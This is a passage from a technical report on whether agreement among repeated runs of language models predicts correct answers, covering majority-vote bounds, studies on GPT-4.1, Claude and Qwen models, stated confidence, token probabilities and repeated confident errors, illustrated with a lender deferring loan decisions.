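Several papers offer statistical guarantees for majority voting, which can look like a way round this problem. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give one for a fixed number of runs. Let $k$ be the number of possible answers, $n$ the number of runs, and $\delta$ the favourite's probability minus that of the runner-up. If the runs are independent and there is a single favourite, then

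$$P(\text{majority answer} \neq a^*) \le (k-1)\, e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

The chance of missing the favourite shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, and it shrinks faster when the favourite has a bigger lead. To push the bound down to 5%, the lender needs

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2} \ln\frac{k-1}{0.05}$$

The bound gives 150 runs for file A, where the lead is 0.2, and ten for file B, where the lead is 0.8. The bound is conservative, and an exact calculation gives about 65 runs for A and three for B. On either calculation, file B, which the model gets wrong, needs far fewer runs to reach the guarantee. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that enough runs make the majority vote "correct" with high probability, but in their theorem a vote is correct if it returns the favourite.

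In practice, nobody knows $\delta$ in advance. The second guarantee therefore comes from a rule that checks the votes after every run and stops when the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running score for the leading answer against the runner-up, starting at 1. In a simple version, the program multiplies the score by 1.5 whenever a new run matches the leader and by 0.5 whenever it matches the runner-up. If the leader is not really ahead, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often it is checked. Eight runs in a row that match the leader bring the score from 1 to 25.6, which is past the limit of 20. A second score compares the leader with all the remaining answers combined, and sampling stops when both scores have passed the limit.

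Results on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, show how little extra runs can add once a model's most likely answer is clear. The majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 61.6% of the time with ten runs and 62.2% with either 50 or 100. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% with ten runs, 37.6% with 50 and 36.6% with 100. If most of the errors had come from random variation on problems where the model's most likely answer was right, ten times as many runs should have removed a good share of them.

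*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a related test, developed with emergency-room triage in mind, where a model's urgency score could determine how long a patient waits for a doctor. The user names an answer in advance, and the test establishes whether it is the model's most probable answer. The test allows for answers that have not yet appeared, which matters when the set of possible answers is not fixed. An answer with a probability of 0.2 has an 11% chance of not appearing in ten runs. On a set of emergency-room cases, the test certified answers from Qwen3-30B at least 98% of the time, after about 12 runs on average.

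Such a certificate is useful because it limits the risk that the majority verdict in a patient's file would have been different in another series of runs. But Ota and colleagues describe the guarantee as "logically distinct" from correctness and suggest combining it with a separate check on the answer.

### Why more runs can lower accuracy

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also claims that accuracy always improves as runs are added, with diminishing returns after about 40. This is true of cases where the model's most likely answer is right. Where that answer is wrong, each additional pair of runs makes the vote more likely to settle on it, so accuracy across a mixture of both kinds of case can rise and then fall.

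Chen and colleagues worked out the mixture for questions with two possible answers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of easy cases, on which a run is right with probability $p_1 > 0.5$. The others are hard cases, on which it is right with probability $p_2 < 0.5$. If $V(p, n)$ is the chance that the majority of $n$ runs is right when each run is right with probability $p$, overall accuracy is

$$F(n) = \alpha\, V(p_1, n) + (1-\alpha)\, V(p_2, n)$$

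The table applies this formula to a population with 60% easy cases, using $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, one of the pairs that Chen and colleagues simulated.

| Runs | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 70% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 15% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

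The easy cases gain quickly and soon have nothing left to gain. The hard ones are closer to an even split, so they lose accuracy slowly and go on losing it long after the gains have stopped. Accuracy peaks at five runs, and by 25 it has dropped below that of a single run. Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the peak:

$$n^* = \frac{2 \ln\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

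For these values it gives 5.2, which rounds to five runs. Using it on real cases requires estimates of $\alpha$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and making those estimates requires some cases with known answers.

Accuracy can also fall before it rises as more runs are added to the vote. If a run is right with probability 0.65 on easy cases and 0.1 on hard ones, the vote settles on wrong answers to the hard cases after only a few runs, while accuracy on the easy cases improves slowly.

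Chen and colleagues also found this rise and fall with a real model. GPT-3.5 judged 500 factual claims, choosing among four verdicts such as "supported" and "not enough evidence". As the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000, the accuracy of the vote first improved and then declined. The effect follows from the arithmetic of voting, so it will also appear in newer models wherever the questions include the right mixture of easy and hard ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reported that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

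More runs can lower accuracy without making the confidence signal worse. In the table's population, agreement approaches 0.85 on the easy cases and 0.6 on the hard ones as the runs increase. A lender with hundreds of runs per file could set a deferral threshold of 0.7, decide the easy cases with almost no errors and defer nearly all the hard ones. Deciding every case by majority vote would give an accuracy close to 60%. If the probabilities of a correct answer were instead 0.65 on the easy cases and 0.1 on the hard ones, agreement would approach 0.65 and 0.9. With the same number of runs, the same threshold would then keep the cases that the model gets wrong and defer those it gets right, because the wrong majority answers would have more agreement than the right ones.

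### What has to hold for agreement to be informative

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) calls agreement a "conditional proxy" for correctness. In its tests, agreement correlated positively with correctness for every combination of model and question set, but the correlation was never above 0.6, and its strength varied with the model, the questions and the level of agreement.

For the spread to track error, settled cases must be wrong much less often than they are right. If a system defers every split case, its selective risk is $w/(r+w)$, where $r$ and $w$ are the numbers of settled cases it gets right and wrong. In the population of 100, this was 15/75, or 20%. With five settled errors among the 75, it would be 7%. With equal numbers of right and wrong settled answers, it would be 50%, the same as in the split cases, and deferring those cases wouldn't lower the error rate. The proportion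 of settled errors has to be measured on cases with known answers, and it isn't always small, as gpt-5.2's repeated errors in telephone triage show.

The level of agreement also has to differ between cases. Suppose repeated runs agree unanimously on 95 files out of 100, but are wrong on ten of them, and split evenly on the other five. Deferring those five lowers the error rate only from 12.5% to 10.5%, because the remaining files all have the same agreement score, so the score can't separate the ten errors from the correct decisions. Some recent models come close to this, as claude-opus-5 did in Han's test of financial cases.

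Training can cause this crowding. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan analyse a method that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. In the idealised version, a favourite with probability $p$ ends up with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\kappa}}{1 + p\,(e^{\kappa}-1)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the training. With $\kappa = 2$, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.92, whether the favourite is right or wrong. Real training can do more than this. In their experiments with a similar reward, which favours a clear lead for the majority answer, the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 100 runs rose from 62.2% to 85.6%, which the formula can't explain, because it never changes which answer is the favourite. But wherever a wrong favourite survives the training, the disagreement that might have exposed it becomes rarer.

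The cases the system handles in use should resemble the cases it was tested on. Suppose the lender measured a selective risk of 20% on the population of 100 and then opened a branch where many applicants live on foreign pensions. Of 100 files at the new branch, 40 are settled and right, 25 are split, and 35 are settled and wrong. The distribution of agreement is the same as before and the system still decides 75% of the files, but its selective risk is now 35/75, or 47%. Monitoring the agreement scores would not reveal the change, so the lender would have to check a sample of the settled decisions against a loan officer's verdicts or later repayments.

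The answers should also depend on the facts of the case. A model that chooses the first of four listed options 80% of the time, whatever the question, would have an agreement of about 0.8 on every case. But if the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, its majority answer would be right only a quarter of the time. Wording can have a similar influence, as in the holiday loan case. Repeated runs keep the order of the options and the wording fixed, so any influence these have on the answer shows up as agreement.

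## How well does agreement predict correct answers in tests?

Tests on questions with known answers usually show that answers with more agreement are correct more often, but the relationship can be too weak to support a decision. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, by Kaihua Ding of the University of Pennsylvania, reports one of the larger tests.

### An audit of 265,000 runs

Ding analysed runs that 53 students on a graduate computer science course submitted for an assignment. Each student made one of three comparisons within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family: the small gpt-4.1-nano against the mid-sized gpt-4.1-mini, mini answering directly against mini with chain-of-thought prompting (which asks a model to write out its reasoning first), or mini against the full gpt-4.1. The students ran every case 50 times at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science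 questions with four options, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On average, two or three students ran each question under the same condition, so Ding could check whether an error recurred when another student worded the prompt differently.

The main measure was the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right, where zero means no relationship. In practice the maximum is a little below 1, because an answer can only be right or wrong. If half the answers were right and every case had a different agreement score, a perfect ranking would give about 0.87. Ding found correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, all statistically significant. They were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA Diamond (0.20 to 0.38). A likely reason is that AIME has a thousand possible answers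 and GPQA Diamond has four, so wrong guesses coincide much less often on AIME.

The table gives the GPQA Diamond results. Coverage and selective risk are for a deferral threshold of 0.8.

| Comparison | Model | Average agreement | Error rate, all cases | Coverage | Selective risk | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and mid-sized | gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
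| | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 49% | 67% | 43% | 0.30 |
| Prompting | gpt-4.1-mini, direct | 0.80 | 48% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
| | gpt-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Mid-sized and full | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| | gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The full gpt-4.1 had the highest agreement but was no more accurate than mini. When at least 80% of its runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 56%. Deferring the other 23% of cases would have lowered its error rate by only four percentage points. For mini with chain-of-thought prompting, the same threshold would have lowered the error rate by 14 points but deferred 41% of cases.

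The students had not recorded which releases of the models they used, so Ding repeated the last comparison with fixed releases and 20 runs on each of 48 GPQA questions. Average agreement was again 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and both got 48% of the questions right, which supports the finding that higher agreement did not come with higher accuracy. The rank correlations were closer this time, at 0.35 and 0.41, and 48 questions are too few to establish a difference that small.

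### Prompting, option order and recurring errors

Chain-of-thought prompting raised mini's share of correct runs by about seven percentage points on both tests. Its effect on how well agreement predicts correctness is less certain. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.03 to 0.27. On AIME, it rose only from 0.55 to 0.58. The lower selective risk in the table is therefore partly due to better answers, and may also reflect a better ranking of them.

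Ding also tested whether the models were agreeing on an answer's content or only on its position in the list. Mini and gpt-4.1 each answered 48 GPQA questions 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options moved, and gpt-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%, though the sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap. Mini's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 35% of questions, and gpt-4.1's did so for 56%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement in the main results therefore reflects a bias toward certain option letters.

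High-agreement errors often recurred across students. Ding called a result confidently wrong if agreement was at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the runs were right. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, 28% of questions were confidently wrong for every student who ran them, and 50% were confidently wrong for at least one student. On two questions whose listed answer was B, most runs chose C for every student in several of the comparisons. The test may be at fault in some of these cases, because Ding considers a minority of the questions ambiguous or mislabelled. AIME errors were often more scattered, without one wrong number recurring each time.

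### Using agreement to choose a model

Some systems save money by starting with a cheap model and passing a case to an expensive one when the runs disagree. Ding simulated this on the students' data. The best accuracy was 36%, compared with 34% when cases were passed on in random order. Using mini for every case gave 40%, and using gpt-4.1 gave 33%. The paper labels these as GPQA results, but they are well below its other GPQA figures and close to its averages across both tests. Disagreement helped to find the harder cases, but the model that received them was no better at answering them.

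Agreement was more useful for reducing the number of runs. Stopping once the runs reached a consensus took about 20 runs per case instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Do the results carry over to newer models?

In a smaller check, Ding ran 48 GPQA questions ten times each on three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had average agreement of 0.94 but answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. When agreement was 0.8 or higher, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet, but the confidence intervals overlap. Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, and calls the check exploratory.

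The Claude models also shared some of gpt-4.1's errors. On 14 questions, both Sonnet and gpt-4.1 were wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. That is roughly twice as many matches as their general preferences for certain letters would produce. Agreement from a second model is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if the models made errors independently.

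The main study has other limits. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and none of the models had been trained to reason at length before answering. The study's accuracy levels are also out of date. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond. If such a model had agreement of 0.8 or more on 77% of the questions, as gpt-4.1 did, at most about 5% of those answers could be wrong. The 48% error rate therefore does not apply to such a model, but Astra's score does not show whether disagreement would identify the 4% of answers it got wrong.

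A brief search found no repeat of the audit on the leading reasoning models of 2026. In the nearest match, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran eight open-weight model set-ups eight times per problem on five problem sets. The set-ups included two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights, so any difference between the two modes must come from the reasoning and not from size or training data.

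Althoubi calculated pairwise agreement among only the wrong runs, which gives the chance that two wrong runs share the same answer. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller Qwen3 on GPQA Diamond. The figure also rose on problems that were difficult in both modes, so the increase was not just due to the remaining errors being on harder problems. This makes errors harder to detect, but reasoning also made them less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

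Strong models can also repeat their answers so consistently that agreement barely helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer in all five runs on 92% to 97% of 77 questions from the American law school entrance exam, and their few errors were identical in all five. Less accurate models can also be consistently wrong. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three open models gave the same wrong answer in all eight runs on between 5% and 19% of one set of financial questions.

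### Short answers, summaries and database queries

Xiao and colleagues tested their consistency hypothesis, that right answers resemble a model's other answers more than wrong answers do. They used three kinds of free-text tasks, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. They generated 30 answers per input, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The models, which are now old, included Granite 13B for answering questions and Code Llama 34B for writing database queries.

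For question answering, an answer's average similarity to the others predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.85 on CoQA and 0.80 on TriviaQA. The pattern is much less dependable for individual questions. When Xiao and colleagues divided a third set, Natural Questions, into small groups, they needed about five or six questions per group for the difference to be statistically significant in at least 60% of groups.

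For database queries, the AUROC reached 0.76 on a set called Spider. This is the cleanest evidence of the three, because a query counted as right only if it returned the same result as the reference query. On two other query sets, the pattern was weaker for a model with further training on this kind of task. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such training may make wrong answers vary less.

The results for summaries are the hardest to interpret. Xiao and colleagues counted a summary as right if its word overlap with a reference summary reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they also used shared words to measure how similar the summaries were to each other. A summary made of common phrases could score well on both measures without being accurate. The problem is milder for question answering, which was also graded by word overlap but required a score of 0.5. The main comparison of confidence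 scores covered questions and queries but not summaries.

### Agents that take several steps

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task. Its runs can differ in the steps it takes as well as in the final answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models tools to search a set of documents, read a document, and submit an answer. Each model answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. These questions require facts from more than one document.

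Mehta counted how many distinct sequences of actions each model took over the ten runs of each question. Models were much more accurate on questions where they took one or two sequences than on questions where they took four or more. The last column of the table shows the gap among the 132 questions that were easy for the four models on average.

| Model | Accuracy, 1–2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more | Gap in points | Gap on easy questions |
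|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 |

Difficulty explains much of the gap, because hard questions cause both more varied behaviour and more errors. After adjusting for difficulty, the link remained significant for Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama but disappeared for Claude. The adjustment may be slightly too strong, because Mehta measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, so a model's own failures count towards a question's difficulty. In the easy group, GPT-5 took four or more sequences on only eight questions and Claude on only nine, so those two gaps are uncertain.

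When deciding which cases to defer, it may not matter whether variation across runs predicts failure directly or only because harder questions produce more of it. A lender who cannot tell in advance which files are hard would still benefit from measuring it. Adjusting for difficulty matters more if the lender already sorts files that way, because repeated runs might then add little.

On hard questions, models that behaved consistently were usually wrong. The four models produced 61 results with one or two distinct sequences on a hard question, and the grading program marked 52 of them wrong. Most of the 52 were real errors, but about 30% were right answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient marking, consistent questions again had higher accuracy than inconsistent ones for all four models.

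Mehta then compared two ways of using three runs. A majority vote improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed gave Claude, GPT-5 and Llama 87% to 88% accuracy on the 54% to 62% of questions they answered. That is 6 to 14 points higher than answering every question from a single run. Gemini gained only about one point, from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though it had the table's widest accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent behaviour. A wide gap therefore does not guarantee that a rule based on matching answers will work.

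In a second experiment, the agents attempted 50 programming tasks. The four models ranked in the same order of variability as on HotpotQA. Mehta did not have results for most of the individual tasks, so this experiment does not show whether more varied runs failed more often.

### Agreement, stated confidence and token probabilities

Two other signals need only one run. A user can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. If the provider makes token probabilities available, a program can also use them to calculate how probable the model's answer was.

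Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared these signals using Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They measured agreement as the average similarity in meaning among five answers and tested it on SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The combined score in the last row multiplies an uncertainty score based on token probabilities by a score based on disagreement among ten answers.

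| Signal | AUROC, SQuAD | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, SQuAD | Calibration error, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Stated confidence, five runs | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Agreement, five runs | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Token probabilities | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Combined | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Token probabilities ranked the answers better than agreement did on both TriviaQA and SQuAD, and they needed no repeated runs. Agreement had the best calibration on TriviaQA and the worst on SQuAD. The comparison is not exact, because the two methods scored different answers. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers scored by token probability were right, compared with 51% of those scored by agreement.

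Xiao and colleagues got the opposite ranking. Similarity between answers had a higher AUROC than average token probability on CoQA (0.85 against 0.75), TriviaQA (0.80 against 0.74) and Spider (0.76 against 0.62). Showing the model its answer and reading the probability it gave to "True" did worse still, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.68.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 17 tasks, using three open reasoning models. Stated confidence was averaged over the runs that gave the majority answer. With eight runs on GPQA Diamond, agreement had an AUROC of 0.75 and stated confidence had 0.81. Stated confidence from a single run also reached 0.75, with about an eighth of the compute. Agreement did better on AIME (0.90 against 0.82) and on law questions (0.67 against 0.59), so which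 signal does better depends on the subject.

A plain average of agreement and stated confidence worked best. On GPQA Diamond, it had an AUROC of 0.80 with two runs and 0.82 with eight. With two runs, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many right and wrong answers have the same score, and stated confidence can help to separate them. Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, with the same total number of tokens, and found that agreement was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning. They suggest that the model may already generate and discard alternatives within a single long run that would otherwise show up as differences between runs.

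In Mehta's tests of agents, by contrast, variation between runs predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did. Three of the models rated their confidence after each run, on 100 questions with five runs each. The measures of variation had AUROCs of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, while stated confidence was close to chance, at 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48. Combining the two did not help. Ding made a similar comparison with gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but the sample was too small to show which was the better predictor, and the model gave a usable confidence figure for only 39 of the questions.

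Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The study compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers, but did not measure agreement between runs.

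In four models answering without a reasoning stage, token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

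The gap between commitment and correctness also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and test. For these models, token probabilities no longer had an advantage over stated confidence, which predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where both were available. This may be because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over a long text rather than concentrated in the final answer.

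Recent models still state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that 72% of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80. A provisional regrading reduced the number of wrong answers and lowered that share to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, so its scores do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

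### Where the studies agree and clash

The table lists the main results side by side. Rank correlations and AUROCs are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Task | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* | GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 family | Rank correlation of agreement with correctness | 0.20–0.38 |
| | AIME | GPT-4.1 family | Same | 0.31–0.59 |
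| Althoubi | Five sets of maths and exam questions | Qwen3, two sizes | Chance that two wrong runs match | Higher with reasoning in 10 of 10 comparisons |
| Xiao and colleagues | Short answers | Granite 13B | AUROC of similarity between answers | 0.80–0.85 |
| | Database queries | Code Llama 34B | Same | 0.76 |
| Mehta | Questions answered with tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 70B | AUROC of variation between runs; of stated confidence | 0.65–0.74; 0.48–0.55 |
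| Hobelsberger and colleagues | Short answers | Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC of agreement; of token probabilities | 0.76–0.79; 0.84 |
| Del and colleagues | Maths | Three open reasoning models | AUROC of agreement; of stated confidence; of both, eight runs | 0.79; 0.81; 0.88 |
| | Humanities | Same | Same | 0.71; 0.73; 0.77 |
| Kumaran | Multiple-choice questions | Four models without reasoning | AUROC of token probabilities; of stated confidence | 0.62–0.80; 0.51–0.68 |

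Agreement predicted correctness better than chance in every study that measured the link, but it tended to be least informative for the most consistent models. In Ding's main study, gpt-4.1 had the lowest correlation on both tests. In Mehta's study, Claude was the most consistent and most accurate model, but variation between its runs predicted failure less well than it did for the other models. The small Claude check is a partial exception, because the correlation was lower for Haiku, the smallest model, than for Opus.

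The results conflict most clearly on stated confidence, which did better than agreement in most of Del and colleagues' tasks but was nearly useless in Mehta's. Several differences in method could explain this. Del and colleagues used models that reason at length and asked for the confidence figure together with the answer, while Mehta asked agents for it in a separate request after each run and used far fewer questions. No single experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

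The results for token probabilities conflict too, even on TriviaQA, which both teams used. Xiao and colleagues compared 30 answers at several temperatures, while Hobelsberger and colleagues compared five at one temperature, so their agreement scores drew on less information. Xiao and colleagues also averaged token probabilities over the tokens in an answer, while Hobelsberger and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer. A lender whose provider withholds token probabilities can choose only between agreement and stated confidence. It can compare the two on the same old files, since every run can produce both a verdict and a confidence figure.

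## Why do runs agree on a wrong answer, and what can catch it?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors in models of different sizes and tested several ways to find them, since the spread across runs cannot reveal them. For each question, they compared the model's greedy answer with 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a repeated error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, using the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy. They counted any other wrong answer as scattered, even if 14 of the 15 samples matched it.

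### Repeated errors in larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The larger models made far fewer scattered errors than the smaller ones, but about the same number of repeated errors or slightly more.

Suppose a small model makes 300 scattered errors and 100 repeated ones, and a large model makes 60 scattered errors and 100 repeated ones. The large model is much more accurate, but disagreement between runs can expose at most 60 of its 160 errors, compared with 300 of the small model's 400.

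All nine models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on current ones. Althoubi's data allow a partial check because they include Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. Without a reasoning stage, two wrong runs gave the same answer slightly less often with the larger model on all five problem sets, for example 61% of the time against 65% on GPQA Diamond. With reasoning, they matched less often with the larger model on three sets and more often on two. Size alone therefore did not make Qwen3's errors more concentrated on the same answers. This doesn't contradict the earlier count, because these figures measure how similar the errors are rather than how many there are.

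Unanimous errors are common on medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found unanimous votes on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical question sets, and 13.4% to 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, the first vote was unanimous on 29% of questions, and 79% of those votes were wrong.

Choosing a more consistent model may not help. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models with similar medical knowledge and found that the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Consistency there meant applying a concept the same way across related prompts, not giving the same answer each time one prompt is repeated. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur, so the finding is relevant to choosing a model but not to deciding which cases to defer.

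### Which signals miss repeated errors?

Tan and colleagues tested detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only scattered errors and the other with only repeated errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two question sets. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

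| Method | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over ten runs | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance on repeated errors in six of the eight tests. This is largely because Tan and colleagues defined those errors in a way that leaves them with almost no spread. Some right answers do have spread, so the errors look more certain. If every error and 80% of the right answers have zero spread, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, because tied pairs count as half and the remaining pairs are all ranked the wrong way round.

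In practice, a system makes both kinds of error, so its overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If the AUROC is 0.90 for scattered errors and 0.45 for repeated ones, the overall figure is 0.81 when a fifth of the errors are repeated and 0.54 when four-fifths are. This may partly explain why agreement tends to be least informative for the most consistent models.

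### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues, whose simulations traced much of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers to a fixed preference on each question, worked with the student data from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. Their unit was a series, meaning the 50 runs that one student made on one question with one model and prompt. They looked only at series with a wrong majority answer and measured agreement with an index:

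$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{average agreement in series with a wrong majority answer}}{(1-p)/(C-1)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of single runs that are right and $C$ is the number of possible answers. The denominator is the share each wrong answer would get if errors were split evenly among the wrong answers. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, $p$ is 0.474 and $C$ is 4, so the denominator is 0.175. The index is 4.94, which corresponds to an average agreement of 0.87.

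They then estimated how much agreement independent runs would produce:

1. The program sets aside one wrong series and counts the answers in the other series on the same question.
2. It simulates many series of independent runs, in which each answer comes up as often as it did in those other series.
3. It keeps the simulated series with a wrong majority answer and calculates their index.
4. It divides the simulated index by the observed one, which gives the share of agreement that a fixed preference explains.

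The program sets a series aside so that it never uses that series' votes to predict that series' agreement. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the simulated index was 4.51, or an agreement of about 0.79. When the simulation spread the errors evenly over the three wrong options, agreement fell to about 0.38. Most of the agreement therefore came from a preference for a particular wrong option on each question.

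| Models | Test | Single runs right | Share explained by a fixed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | GPQA Diamond | 38–55% | 0.81–0.93 |
| | AIME | 12–38% | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | GPQA Diamond | 40–49% | 1.00–1.01 |
| | AIME | 1–22% | 1.01–1.06 |

The open-weight models came from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families. Each model answered every question in four series of 32 runs, always with the same prompt. A fixed preference accounted for all the agreement in their wrong series. The shares slightly above 1 arise because the program estimated each preference from only three other series. Simulations with no other effect produced nearly the same excess.

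The unexplained agreement in GPT-4.1's AIME runs may come from the students' prompts. If one student's wording leads the model to a wrong number that rarely appears in other students' runs, those runs will not predict the agreement in that student's series. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between series, the simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement on AIME. Such variation could explain the whole gap, though the simulation overshoots too much to be a precise model of it.

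A model's preferred answer may also shift from one series of runs to another, even when agreement within one series is high. Across two series with nominally the same settings, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer changed on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Where agreement on GPQA was at least 0.98, the majority answer still changed 17% of the time.

The difference in errors between GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models could come from either the models or the procedure, because all the GPT-4.1 data came from students who wrote their own prompts, while all the open-weight data came from one fixed procedure. Accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Qwen3.5-122B got 22% of its AIME runs right, which is within GPT-4.1's range, and a fixed preference still explained all of the agreement among its runs. Running GPT-4.1 under the fixed procedure would help settle the question.

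### Where a wrong preference might come from

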